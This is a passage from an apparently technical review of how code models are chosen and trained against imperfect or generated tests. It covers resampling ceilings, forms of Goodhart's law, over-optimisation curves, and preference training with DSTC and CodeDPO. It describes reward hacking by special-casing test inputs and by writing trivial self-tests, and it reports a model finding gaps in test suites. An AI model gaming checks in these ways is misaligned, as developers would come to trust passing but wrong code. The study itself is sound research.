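In recent work, adding agreement to a simple count of passes seems to help only a little. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, switching from the count to CodeT raised accuracy from 22.1 to 22.9 per cent for the 7B model and from 33.2 to 34.3 per cent for the 14B. Running the top-scoring programs on fresh inputs and choosing from the largest group with matching outputs gave 24.4 per cent for the 7B and 33.8 per cent for the 14B.

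CodeT's grouping rule may be part of the problem, since it separates two programs that differ on a single test out of 500. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) replace it with a softer measure, the share of tests on which two programs get the same result. They prove that this gives a less noisy estimate than the strict comparison, with a guaranteed advantage that grows with the number of test suites. With seven recent open models, soft selection rules, including one that rewards the share of tests passed instead of only full passes, consistently beat strict ones. However, programs that share a misreading also resemble one another, so softening offers no obvious protection against shared error.

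Chen, Hong and colleagues derive a scoring rule from the probabilities. It beat the strongest existing rule by up to 50 per cent in relative terms where correct programs were scarcest. But the rule assumes that wrong programs seldom pass wrong tests, so it is weakest on tasks where they often do.

### Drawing again until something passes

Resampling doesn't rank programs at all. It accepts the first one that passes. Let c be the chance that a sampled program is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. The chance that attempt k is the first to pass, and that the program is correct, is (1 − c − f)ᵏ⁻¹c. Adding this up over N attempts gives

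chance of ending with a correct program = c/(c + f) × [1 − (1 − c − f)ᴺ]

The bracket is the chance that at least one program passes, and it rises towards 1 as N grows. The fraction c/(c + f) is the accuracy among accepted programs and does not depend on N. Drawing a thousand programs instead of ten therefore raises a developer's chance of finding one that passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

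Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for choosing at random among all accepted programs and proves a matching result for best-of-n. As n grows, the chance of picking a correct program approaches the share of correct programs among those with the highest score the model's programs can reach. For the median task with two weak tests, that share is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60 per cent, which is where correctness stalled.

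Although the ceiling for any single task is constant, accuracy over a set of tasks drops as the number of attempts increases. Consider an easy task with c = 0.30 and f = 0.10 and a hard one with c = 0.01 and f = 0.04. Accepted programs are correct 75 per cent of the time on the easy task and 20 per cent on the hard one. The table shows results for a set with equal numbers of each.

| Attempt | Accepted at this attempt: share correct | Tasks so far with a correct answer | With a wrong answer | With none |
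|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 16% | 7% | 78% |
| 5 | 51% | 37% | 21% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 41% | 28% | 30% |
| 20 | 20% | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| 100 | 20% | 47% | 52% | under 1% |

By the tenth attempt nearly all the easy tasks have an answer, so most new acceptances come from hard tasks. The share of tasks with a correct answer never falls, so if wrong answers do no harm there is no reason to stop. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worth making only while more than half of new acceptances are correct, which here means stopping after five attempts. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the developer should stop after one. If it does four times as much, it is better not to use the model on these tasks.

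### The experiment by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on real models by asking whether a weak model could match a strong one through repeated attempts. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then counted an accepted program as correct if it also passed the extended suite, HumanEval+ or MBPP+. The models ranged from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, and most generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. After dropping tasks where the two suites contradicted each other or the extended suite was faulty, they had 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

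Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. Resampling cannot close this gap, however many attempts are allowed, because its accuracy approaches the accuracy among accepted programs as attempts increase.

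Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 per cent of the accepted programs were correct, and the link with model strength was steeper on these tasks. The researchers also read ten of the false positives. Some had logic errors, such as converting decimals to whole numbers, which went undetected because the original tests used only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. False positives also broke instructions about naming and commenting more often than correct programs did.

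To find the best limit on the number of attempts, the study scored each correct answer as 1, gave each wrong answer a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and scored 0 when no program passed. The scoring did not count the computing used. The study replayed the samples in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

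They attribute this, as in the example above, to easy tasks dropping out early and the remaining hard ones producing more false positives. Their two-type model uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeds in 87 per cent of attempts on easy tasks and 13 per cent on hard ones. The tests reject three-quarters of its wrong programs. With these values, accepted programs are correct 96 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 37 per cent on hard ones, and the best number of attempts is three or fewer for costs between 0.7 and 2.

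The ceiling follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the models tested. The finding that the best number of attempts is low is less general. The false-positive rate climbed steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts are worthwhile with those families when errors do little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also treat every failure on the extended tests as a real error, but the audit in the previous section suggests that only about half of such failures on MBPP are real. If so, the true ceilings on MBPP are higher.

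### Does a stronger model make the tests safer?

Iyengar re-analysed the HumanEval and MBPP programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that wrong programs are more likely to pass when a stronger model wrote them. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna 7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this share and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models. This looks like the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues' result. Iyengar calls his analysis a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

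As models improve, their wrong programs can pass more often even while a smaller share of the programs that pass is wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of its wrong programs pass. Then 4.5 per cent of all its programs are false positives, and they make up 31 per cent of what the tests accept. A strong model might be right 85 per cent of the time and have 30 per cent of its wrong programs pass. False positives are again 4.5 per cent of all its programs, but only 5 per cent of what the tests accept. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, shows algebraically that if the chance of a wrong answer passing is fixed, the share of accepted answers that are wrong must fall as the model improves. In the code data that chance rises, but evidently not fast enough to reverse the trend.

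When a stronger model writes the programs, a larger share of those that pass the same tests are correct, but the errors that remain are harder for those tests to catch. An error rate measured with an old model therefore does not apply to its successor.

Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from three models on CodeContests, using the example tests that contestants see to accept programs and the full set to check them. Wrong programs again passed more often when they came from stronger models. On most tasks, though, the example tests accepted no wrong programs, and the false positives were concentrated on a few. He proves that false positives can lower the success rate by at most N × f compared with tests that never accept a wrong program, so the loss is small when there are few attempts and f is small.

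### Resampling against generated tests

All of those results use human-written tests, and Stroebl and colleagues assume that such tests never reject a correct program. They argue that such false negatives would matter less, because one can keep sampling until a correct program passes. They add that the tests for some task might reject every correct program, but that it is "unclear if this is a problem that arises in practice".

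If the developer requires programs to pass every generated test, a single wrong test rejects every correct program, so c and c/(c + f) are both exactly zero. Resampling then returns either nothing or a wrong program, and the longer it runs, the more likely it is to return a wrong program.

Checks other than generated tests also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which presents a benchmark where coding agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's own checking code. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the model was blamed at first.

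A developer can relax the rule and accept any program that passes four tests out of five. A correct program is then accepted even if one test is wrong, but so is a wrong program that fails only one correct test. The developer can also stop resampling if no program has passed after a set number of attempts, and then inspect the tests. On a task where c is zero, this limits the number of attempts that could produce a false positive.

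## Why can more optimisation lower true quality instead of merely stalling?

As n grows, best-of-n ends up picking at random among the top-scoring programs, so more selection lowers correctness when those programs are correct less often than the ones scoring just below them. In the median task with the wrong third test, programs that pass one test are wrong (C), programs that pass two are correct (A) and programs that pass all three are wrong (B). With only the two weak tests, correctness stops improving but doesn't fall.

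In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Like much of the theory, this result was worked out for scores that can grow without limit, whereas a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

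### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways a proxy can fail by their cause.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. A program that gives the right output on 80 per cent of valid inputs will pass five randomly chosen correct tests about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some programs that pass every test do so by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

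*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. Suppose a developer reads 200 passing programs, all of kinds the model ordinarily writes, and finds nearly all of them correct. Long training can make other kinds of program more common, including some the model used to write once in ten thousand attempts, such as a function with a separate branch for each test input. The developer's sample doesn't show whether those programs are correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

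*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the developer's intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. Normally a program passes the tests because the model can solve the task, and that same ability makes the program correct. If the developer pastes the tests into the instructions, a program can also pass because the model copied the expected outputs into it. The Woodall-number function that returned true only for 383 probably arose this way.

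*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, a model that wrote both programs and tests, and was rewarded whenever a program passed, could test only empty lists and other inputs that no program gets wrong. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies. That is no longer safe to assume, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 found gaps in the tests for more than half the tasks in Rajan's audit when told to search for them.

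These mechanisms often occur together. They differ in whether they can produce a decline, and regressional Goodhart, in its simplest form, cannot.

### Independent noise

Let X be the true quality of an answer, Z an error that is independent of X, and X + Z the proxy score. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of an answer with proxy score s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

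where E is an average and Var a variance. The formula is exact if X and Z both follow normal distributions. It is approximately right if X is normal and Z stays within a narrow range.

The fraction at the end is the share of any rise in the proxy that is real. It lies between 0 and 1, so the real gain is smaller than the rise in the proxy but never negative. The table gives expected gains under best-of-n when X and Z are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the fraction one half.

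| n | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The gap between the columns keeps widening, and true quality keeps rising anyway.

The same thing happens with tests if their errors are random. Suppose 30 per cent of programs are correct. A correct program passes each of three tests with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, independently of the other tests. Then 3 per cent of the programs that pass exactly one test are correct, compared with 27 per cent of those that pass exactly two and 83 per cent of those that pass all three. Each further pass makes a program more likely to be correct, so best-of-n improves until it levels off at 83 per cent.

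A wrong expected output is a systematic error, because it always favours programs with the matching mistake, so the formula no longer applies.

Even a proxy that is right on average can fail under selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for middling answers vary widely around the correct value. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers, so no amount of selection raises quality above the middling range.

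### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues' founding measurement of over-optimisation used instructions of the kind people give to a chatbot. Their gold model was a reward model (a network trained to score answers) with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They set the original model's average gold score to zero.

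Two formulas fit the rise and fall of the gold score. In them, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy.

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The peaks follow from setting the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It is back at zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the score returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out, at d = exp(a/b). (Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

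For best-of-n with n = 1,000, the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so d is about 2.4. The researchers chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

KL distance grows so slowly with n that best-of-n is hard to over-optimise severely. If the gold score peaked at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, it would not return to zero until 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit, because its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly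 on preference pairs.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimising against them did less damage. Larger models being trained gained less from optimisation because they started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

This effect is more irregular on a single question than averages show. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

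Independent noise cannot explain a decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on, and a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true. Kwa and colleagues point to dependence between error and quality, where the features that earn undeserved score also make answers worse. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper tests its explanation directly.

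### How much optimisation the data can support

Those formulas leave out how much data went into the proxy. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law that includes it. In their model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers, and may move at most K nats from the original model. The average gain in true quality then cannot exceed

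σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

This expression has two ceilings, one set by the budget and one by the data, and the lower one applies. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of eᴷ answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nothing is known about the others. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

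They advise stopping at a K of about log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so this means letting n grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times the data yields roughly 40 per cent more gain.

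The test of the law used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80 per cent for √M. Peak gold score still grew with M when a third of the labels were randomly reversed, though the fit was slightly looser.

The stopping rule has less support than the growth law. The experiments found each peak by looking at the gold score, so they measure the peak's height but don't test whether it falls at log(pM). A developer using the rule would also have to guess p.

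This bound also differs from the 2022 curves in that it flattens and never falls. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, its average score equals the average true quality, so raising the score cannot lower true quality. In this model, true quality can fall only if the proxy overrates some answers relative to the evidence for them. A raw pass rate routinely does this because it gives a dubious test the same weight as a sound one.

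### What changes when the reward is a test result

The pass rate and the share of correct programs must lie between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues' two formulas both eventually fall without limit, so neither can describe optimisation against a test suite at large distances from the initial policy.

Tied top scores also limit selection. If a share p of the model's programs have the top score, best-of-n can never move further than log(1/p) from the original model. With p = 0.3, that limit is 1.2 nats, however many programs the developer samples. In reinforcement learning, a method that compares samples with one another gets no training signal from a task once every sample for that task passes.

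Correctness on a single task has no turning point when the reward is all-or-nothing, because selection can only shift probability from failing programs to passing ones. Correctness therefore changes linearly with the pass rate, moving from its starting value towards the share of passing programs that are correct. It rises throughout if that share is above the starting value and falls throughout if it is below.

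True quality across a whole set of tasks can still rise and then fall. Suppose that on half the tasks the tests are perfect and the model is right 30 per cent of the time. On the other half the model is right 50 per cent of the time, but the tests reject every correct program and accept only one misreading of the task, which makes up 1 per cent of the samples. When no sample passes, the developer picks one at random.

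| n | Correct, perfect tests | Correct, faulty tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 46% | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 18% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

For half the tasks the best n is 1, and for the other half a larger n is always better. As n grows, average quality rises early because correct programs are common, and falls only later because the misreading is rare. A developer who tracked only the average might conclude that n = 10 is the right setting, though it is not the best for either half.

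Scoring by pass rate allows a turning point on a single task, as in the median example. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four patterns for best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They state a theorem that there is never more than one turning point. This holds if the chance of being correct changes direction at most once as the score rises, but there could be more turning points if that chance rose, fell and rose again. They also assume that no two answers have the same score, but ties are normal with three to five tests.

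### Can heavy-tailed error affect a test reward?

The most pessimistic result in this literature concerns errors with a *heavy tail*, which means that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's scores have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The model can do this by very occasionally giving an answer that the proxy vastly overrates. An answer with a score of 1,000, given one time in a thousand, adds 1 to the average, and the rarer and more extreme the answer, the less KL divergence is needed to add that same 1.

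With a reward between 0 and 1, this is impossible. One lucky pass in a thousand attempts adds at most 0.001 to the average. By Pinsker's inequality, raising the average pass rate by g takes at least 2g² nats of KL divergence, so going from 0.3 to 0.8 takes at least half a nat. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. They add that a bounded score can still behave as if it had a heavy tail if its values get large enough, but a pass rate never gets that large. An uncapped bonus for fast programs, added to the test score, might reach such values.

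A bounded reward does not prevent an ordinary decline. In the median example, all the scores lie between 0 and 1 and correctness still falls towards zero. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse beyond some n even when proxy and true reward are both bounded. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems marked right or wrong, they also saw the share of right answers rise and then drop as n grew. But their proxy was a learned reward model, whose scores have many more levels than a handful of tests can give.

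### Penalties on distance

Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to where it started. Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty and found no measurable difference in the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

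*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact effect of ideal training with a KL penalty. Training multiplies the frequency of each answer by a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the weights are scaled to average 1 over the original model's answers, the gain in true quality is the covariance between true quality and weight over those answers. This means training helps if the answers it makes more common tend to be the better ones.

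Two answers with the same score get the same weight, so a KL penalty cannot separate a correct program from a wrong one that passes the same number of tests. It controls only how strongly the score counts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, passing multiplies a program's weight by e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. This multiplier grows without limit as λ approaches 0, even though the reward itself is bounded.

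For the median task with the wrong third test, the formula gives these results.

| Penalty strength λ | Correct | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 57% |
| 0.73 (the best value) | 32% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 98% |

Even the best penalty gains only two points. Best-of-2 reached 39 per cent on the same suite because it uses only the ranking of the programs, so Program B's extra pass counts for less. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially as λ shrinks. Their experiments did not cover over-optimisation, so the support for this part comes from earlier measurements, such as those by Gao and colleagues.

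Huang, Block and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which more heavily penalises making any single answer much more common than it was. On GSM8K, accuracy under their method rose with n and then stayed level where best-of-n declined. The developer still has to choose how strict the penalty is. The gentler forms of best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues recommend also need tuning, which they do using measurements of true quality. Both approaches limit the damage from a bad proxy, but setting them well requires knowing how bad the proxy is.

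### Ensembles of judges

Averaging several reward models should help if their mistakes differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which it often helped. The benefit was greater when the models differed before they were trained as judges, and it disappeared for failures that they all shared.

The arithmetic is discouraging. If J judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth only

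J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. When Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the same limit by another route. As an ensemble of randomly drawn judges grows, the trained model approaches the one that the average judge would produce, and if the average judge is biased, so is the result.

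In their largest comparison, Afrin and Shihab had panels of one to five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated their picks less. No more sophisticated way of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. The model writing the answers was tiny and solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the size of the gain may not transfer to stronger models.

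Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, its scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell the two cases apart, so doing so requires outside evidence about quality.

A test suite is also a kind of ensemble, in which each test is a judge and the test writer's misreadings are the shared error. If every even-length test for the median task had the same fault as the third one, the pass/fail table would not show whether the tests or Program A were wrong.

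## What happens when preference pairs are labelled by generated tests?

Best-of-n uses a test verdict once, to pick the answer to a single task. Preference learning trains the model on the verdict, so a wrong test for the median function can also affect how the model writes other programs. Model developers accept this risk because human labels take a long time to collect. For *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked software developers to compare pairs of programs. Each task took three people a combined 23.4 minutes, and between 15.1 and 40.3 per cent of the tasks still remained unsolved.

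### DPO and KTO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds on a result from the previous section: ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies an answer's frequency by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. DPO reads this backwards. If training has changed an answer's probability from π_ref(y) to π(y), the model behaves as if the answer's score were β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the task. Here β is the strength of the penalty. The *margin* of a preference pair is the gap between the two implied scores:

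m = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

The loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the model's implied probability that the chosen answer is better. Training starts at m = 0, where the loss is 0.69, and lowers the loss by raising m. The size of the gradient with respect to m is proportional to 1 − σ(m), so it is largest for pairs where the model currently favours the rejected answer, and some of those pairs will be mislabelled.

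The loss depends only on the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, so training can lower it by making the rejected program less likely without making the chosen one more likely. The freed probability goes to other programs, which may be good or bad.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) labels each program individually as desirable or undesirable, instead of using pairs. The loss compares the program's change in log-probability with a reference point, which is roughly how far the model has moved overall. Training pushes desirable programs above that point and undesirable ones below it. A developer can therefore use one passing program and nineteen failing ones without discarding any. The loss curve is also flat at both ends, so a program far on the wrong side of the reference point has little influence on training. In theory, this should make KTO more tolerant of wrong labels.

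### From test errors to label errors

A preference pair can go wrong in three ways. If it is reversed, like B over A on the median task, it trains the model towards the mistake. If both programs are wrong, it moves probability away from one fault without directly supporting a correct program, though this may still be useful when the rejected program is much worse. If both are correct, the model learns to avoid a working program, perhaps one that was rejected because the test writer expected a tuple where the task allows a list.

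How often each happens depends on the tests and on the model that writes the programs. The invented cases below assume that the developer picks one passing and one failing program at random, and that test errors are random. All figures are percentages, and rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Programs that are correct | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Useful pairs | Both wrong | Both correct | Reversed |
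|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 20 | 68 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 5 | 71 | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 46 | 36 | 10 | 8 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 31 | 3 | 62 | 5 |

Reversed pairs are rare throughout, because they occur only when the tests pass an incorrect program and reject a correct one. The last two rows use equally reliable tests, but the stronger model gets far fewer useful pairs because most of its failing programs are correct. As a model improves, tests that reject correct programs become the bigger problem for building pairs.

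These averages don't show what happens on a badly tested task. On the median task with the wrong third test, only B passes every test. Three in eight pairs are then B over A, five in eight are B over C, and none is useful.

### DSTC

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report the clearest measured case of harm. Their method, DSTC, uses only programs and tests generated by the model being trained. Their main model was StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, and its instructions came from a dataset in which the StarCoder2 family had already filtered its own answers by running them. A much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, wrote new tests and judged only 48 per cent of those answers correct.

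DSTC prompts the model for reasoning, a program, an explanation and tests, in that order. The model therefore writes each test after a program that may be faulty. Huang and colleagues found that models in this situation copy the program's faults into the tests' expected outputs. DSTC reduces the effect of these errors by running every program against the tests from all the samples.

The researchers then checked the pairs using tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In the baseline set, they judged 45.1 per cent of the chosen programs and 23.1 per cent of the rejected ones to be correct. In 26.2 per cent of pairs, the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed. The remaining rows of this table are calculated by subtraction.

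| Verdict of the outside tests | Baseline pairs | DSTC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen passes, rejected fails | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Both pass | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Both fail | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Chosen fails, rejected passes | 4.2% | 1.7% |

About half the baseline pairs seem to contain two wrong programs, while reversed pairs are uncommon. A model also wrote the outside tests, and any correct programs they reject will inflate the "both fail" row. The paper's text gives 36.9 per cent as the share of DSTC pairs in which both programs pass or both fail. In its table, however, 36.9 per cent is the share of useful pairs, and the share with equal verdicts is 61.4 per cent.

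DSTC changes the pairs in two ways. The first, *minimax selection*, starts from a grid showing which programs pass which tests.

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test.

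DSTC then joins each program to its test, with a sentence in between stating that the code should satisfy the assertions that follow. The model trains on the combined text. Even if a test is wrong, the chosen program still passes its test and the rejected program still fails its test.

Suppose DSTC is given one copy each of A, B and C, with the three original median tests. It chooses B, which passes the most tests, and pairs it with the hardest test B passes, the wrong assertion `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2`. The easiest test that some program fails is `median([3,1,2]) == 2`, so DSTC rejects C, which fails it. This leaves A alone and turns a possible reversed pair into a pair of wrong programs, but DSTC still trains the model to write B together with a false assertion. This happens because DSTC prefers hard tests, and a test that few programs pass is often wrong.

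The table below gives results for StarCoder2-15B as the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt. BigCodeBench tasks have more complex instructions and varied function calls. The table lists the version with structured descriptions first, then the version with plain instructions.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, all | BigCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
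| None | 72.0 | 62.2 | 75.2 | 60.9 | 45.1 / 37.6 | 14.9 / 12.2 |
| Plain DPO | 70.1 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 62.2 | 46.6 / 38.1 | 14.2 / 12.2 |
| Plain KTO | 62.8 | 54.3 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 46.6 / 38.1 | 15.5 / 8.1 |
| DSTC + DPO | 74.4 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 47.5 / 37.9 | 16.2 / 12.8 |
| DSTC + KTO | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 47.1 / 38.9 | 16.9 / 14.2 |

Plain KTO lost a net 15 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and 13 on the stricter HumanEval+. Its MBPP scores hardly moved and three of its four BigCodeBench scores rose, so this doesn't look like a general loss of coding ability. Plain DPO's scores fell much less, contrary to what the shapes of the two loss functions suggest. KTO may have done worse because it treats every chosen program as good, and more than half of them failed the outside tests. DPO assumes only that the chosen program is better than the rejected one. Nobody has tested this explanation.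 Liu and colleagues report scores only at the end of training, so it is also unclear whether the KTO model got better before it got worse.

KTO gained 4.3 points on HumanEval+ with DSTC's pairs instead of losing 7.9. Training DeepSeek-Coder-33B with DSTC and DPO raised its score on the same benchmark from 70.1 to 72.0 and improved six of its other seven scores.

The researchers conclude that both parts of DSTC are necessary, but their results support selection more strongly than joining. Without minimax selection, the DPO model did worse on seven of eight scores, and HumanEval+ fell back to 62.2. Without joining, it did worse on four, the same on one and better on three. The differences are small, and the 2.4-point gain on HumanEval amounts to four tasks. All the scores come from greedy decoding, which takes the model's most likely next token at every step, and the paper reports no repeated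 training runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

### PLUM and CodeDPO

*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues) and *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) use a stronger model to write the tests, and both report larger gains. The first section described how *PLUM* builds its pairs.

| | DSTC | PLUM | CodeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the programs | Model in training | Model in training | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
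| Who writes the tests | Model in training | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
| Check on the tests | Choice of test for each pair | GPT-4's own solution must pass | Weights based on which programs pass |
| Chosen program | Passes the most tests | Passes every test | Has the highest weighted score |
| Gain on HumanEval+, in points | 1.9 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 5.5 (six models, KTO) | 4.3 to 12.2 (eight models) |

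CodeDPO samples 15 programs and 15 tests per task and starts every program and test with a score of 1. It then repeatedly raises each program's score according to the scores of the tests it passes, and each test's score according to the scores of the programs that pass it. It discards pairs whose programs have nearly equal scores. This leaves 93,000 pairs for correctness, and CodeDPO adds 21,000 for speed.

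CodeDPO's weighting makes an isolated wrong test count for less, but it can't rank A above B on the median task. B passes every test that A passes plus one more, so it scores higher under any positive weights. With the usual mix of 30 A, 20 B and 50 C, B scores 50 per cent higher than A on a plain count of passed tests and about 17 per cent higher with CodeDPO's weights.

The best evidence that models can learn from imperfect tests is a comparison in which Zhang, Li and colleagues changed only how they chose the preference pairs. The table shows HumanEval+ scores for two small models.

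| Pairs | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| Two programs picked at random | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Pass every test against fail any | 29.9 | 48.2 |
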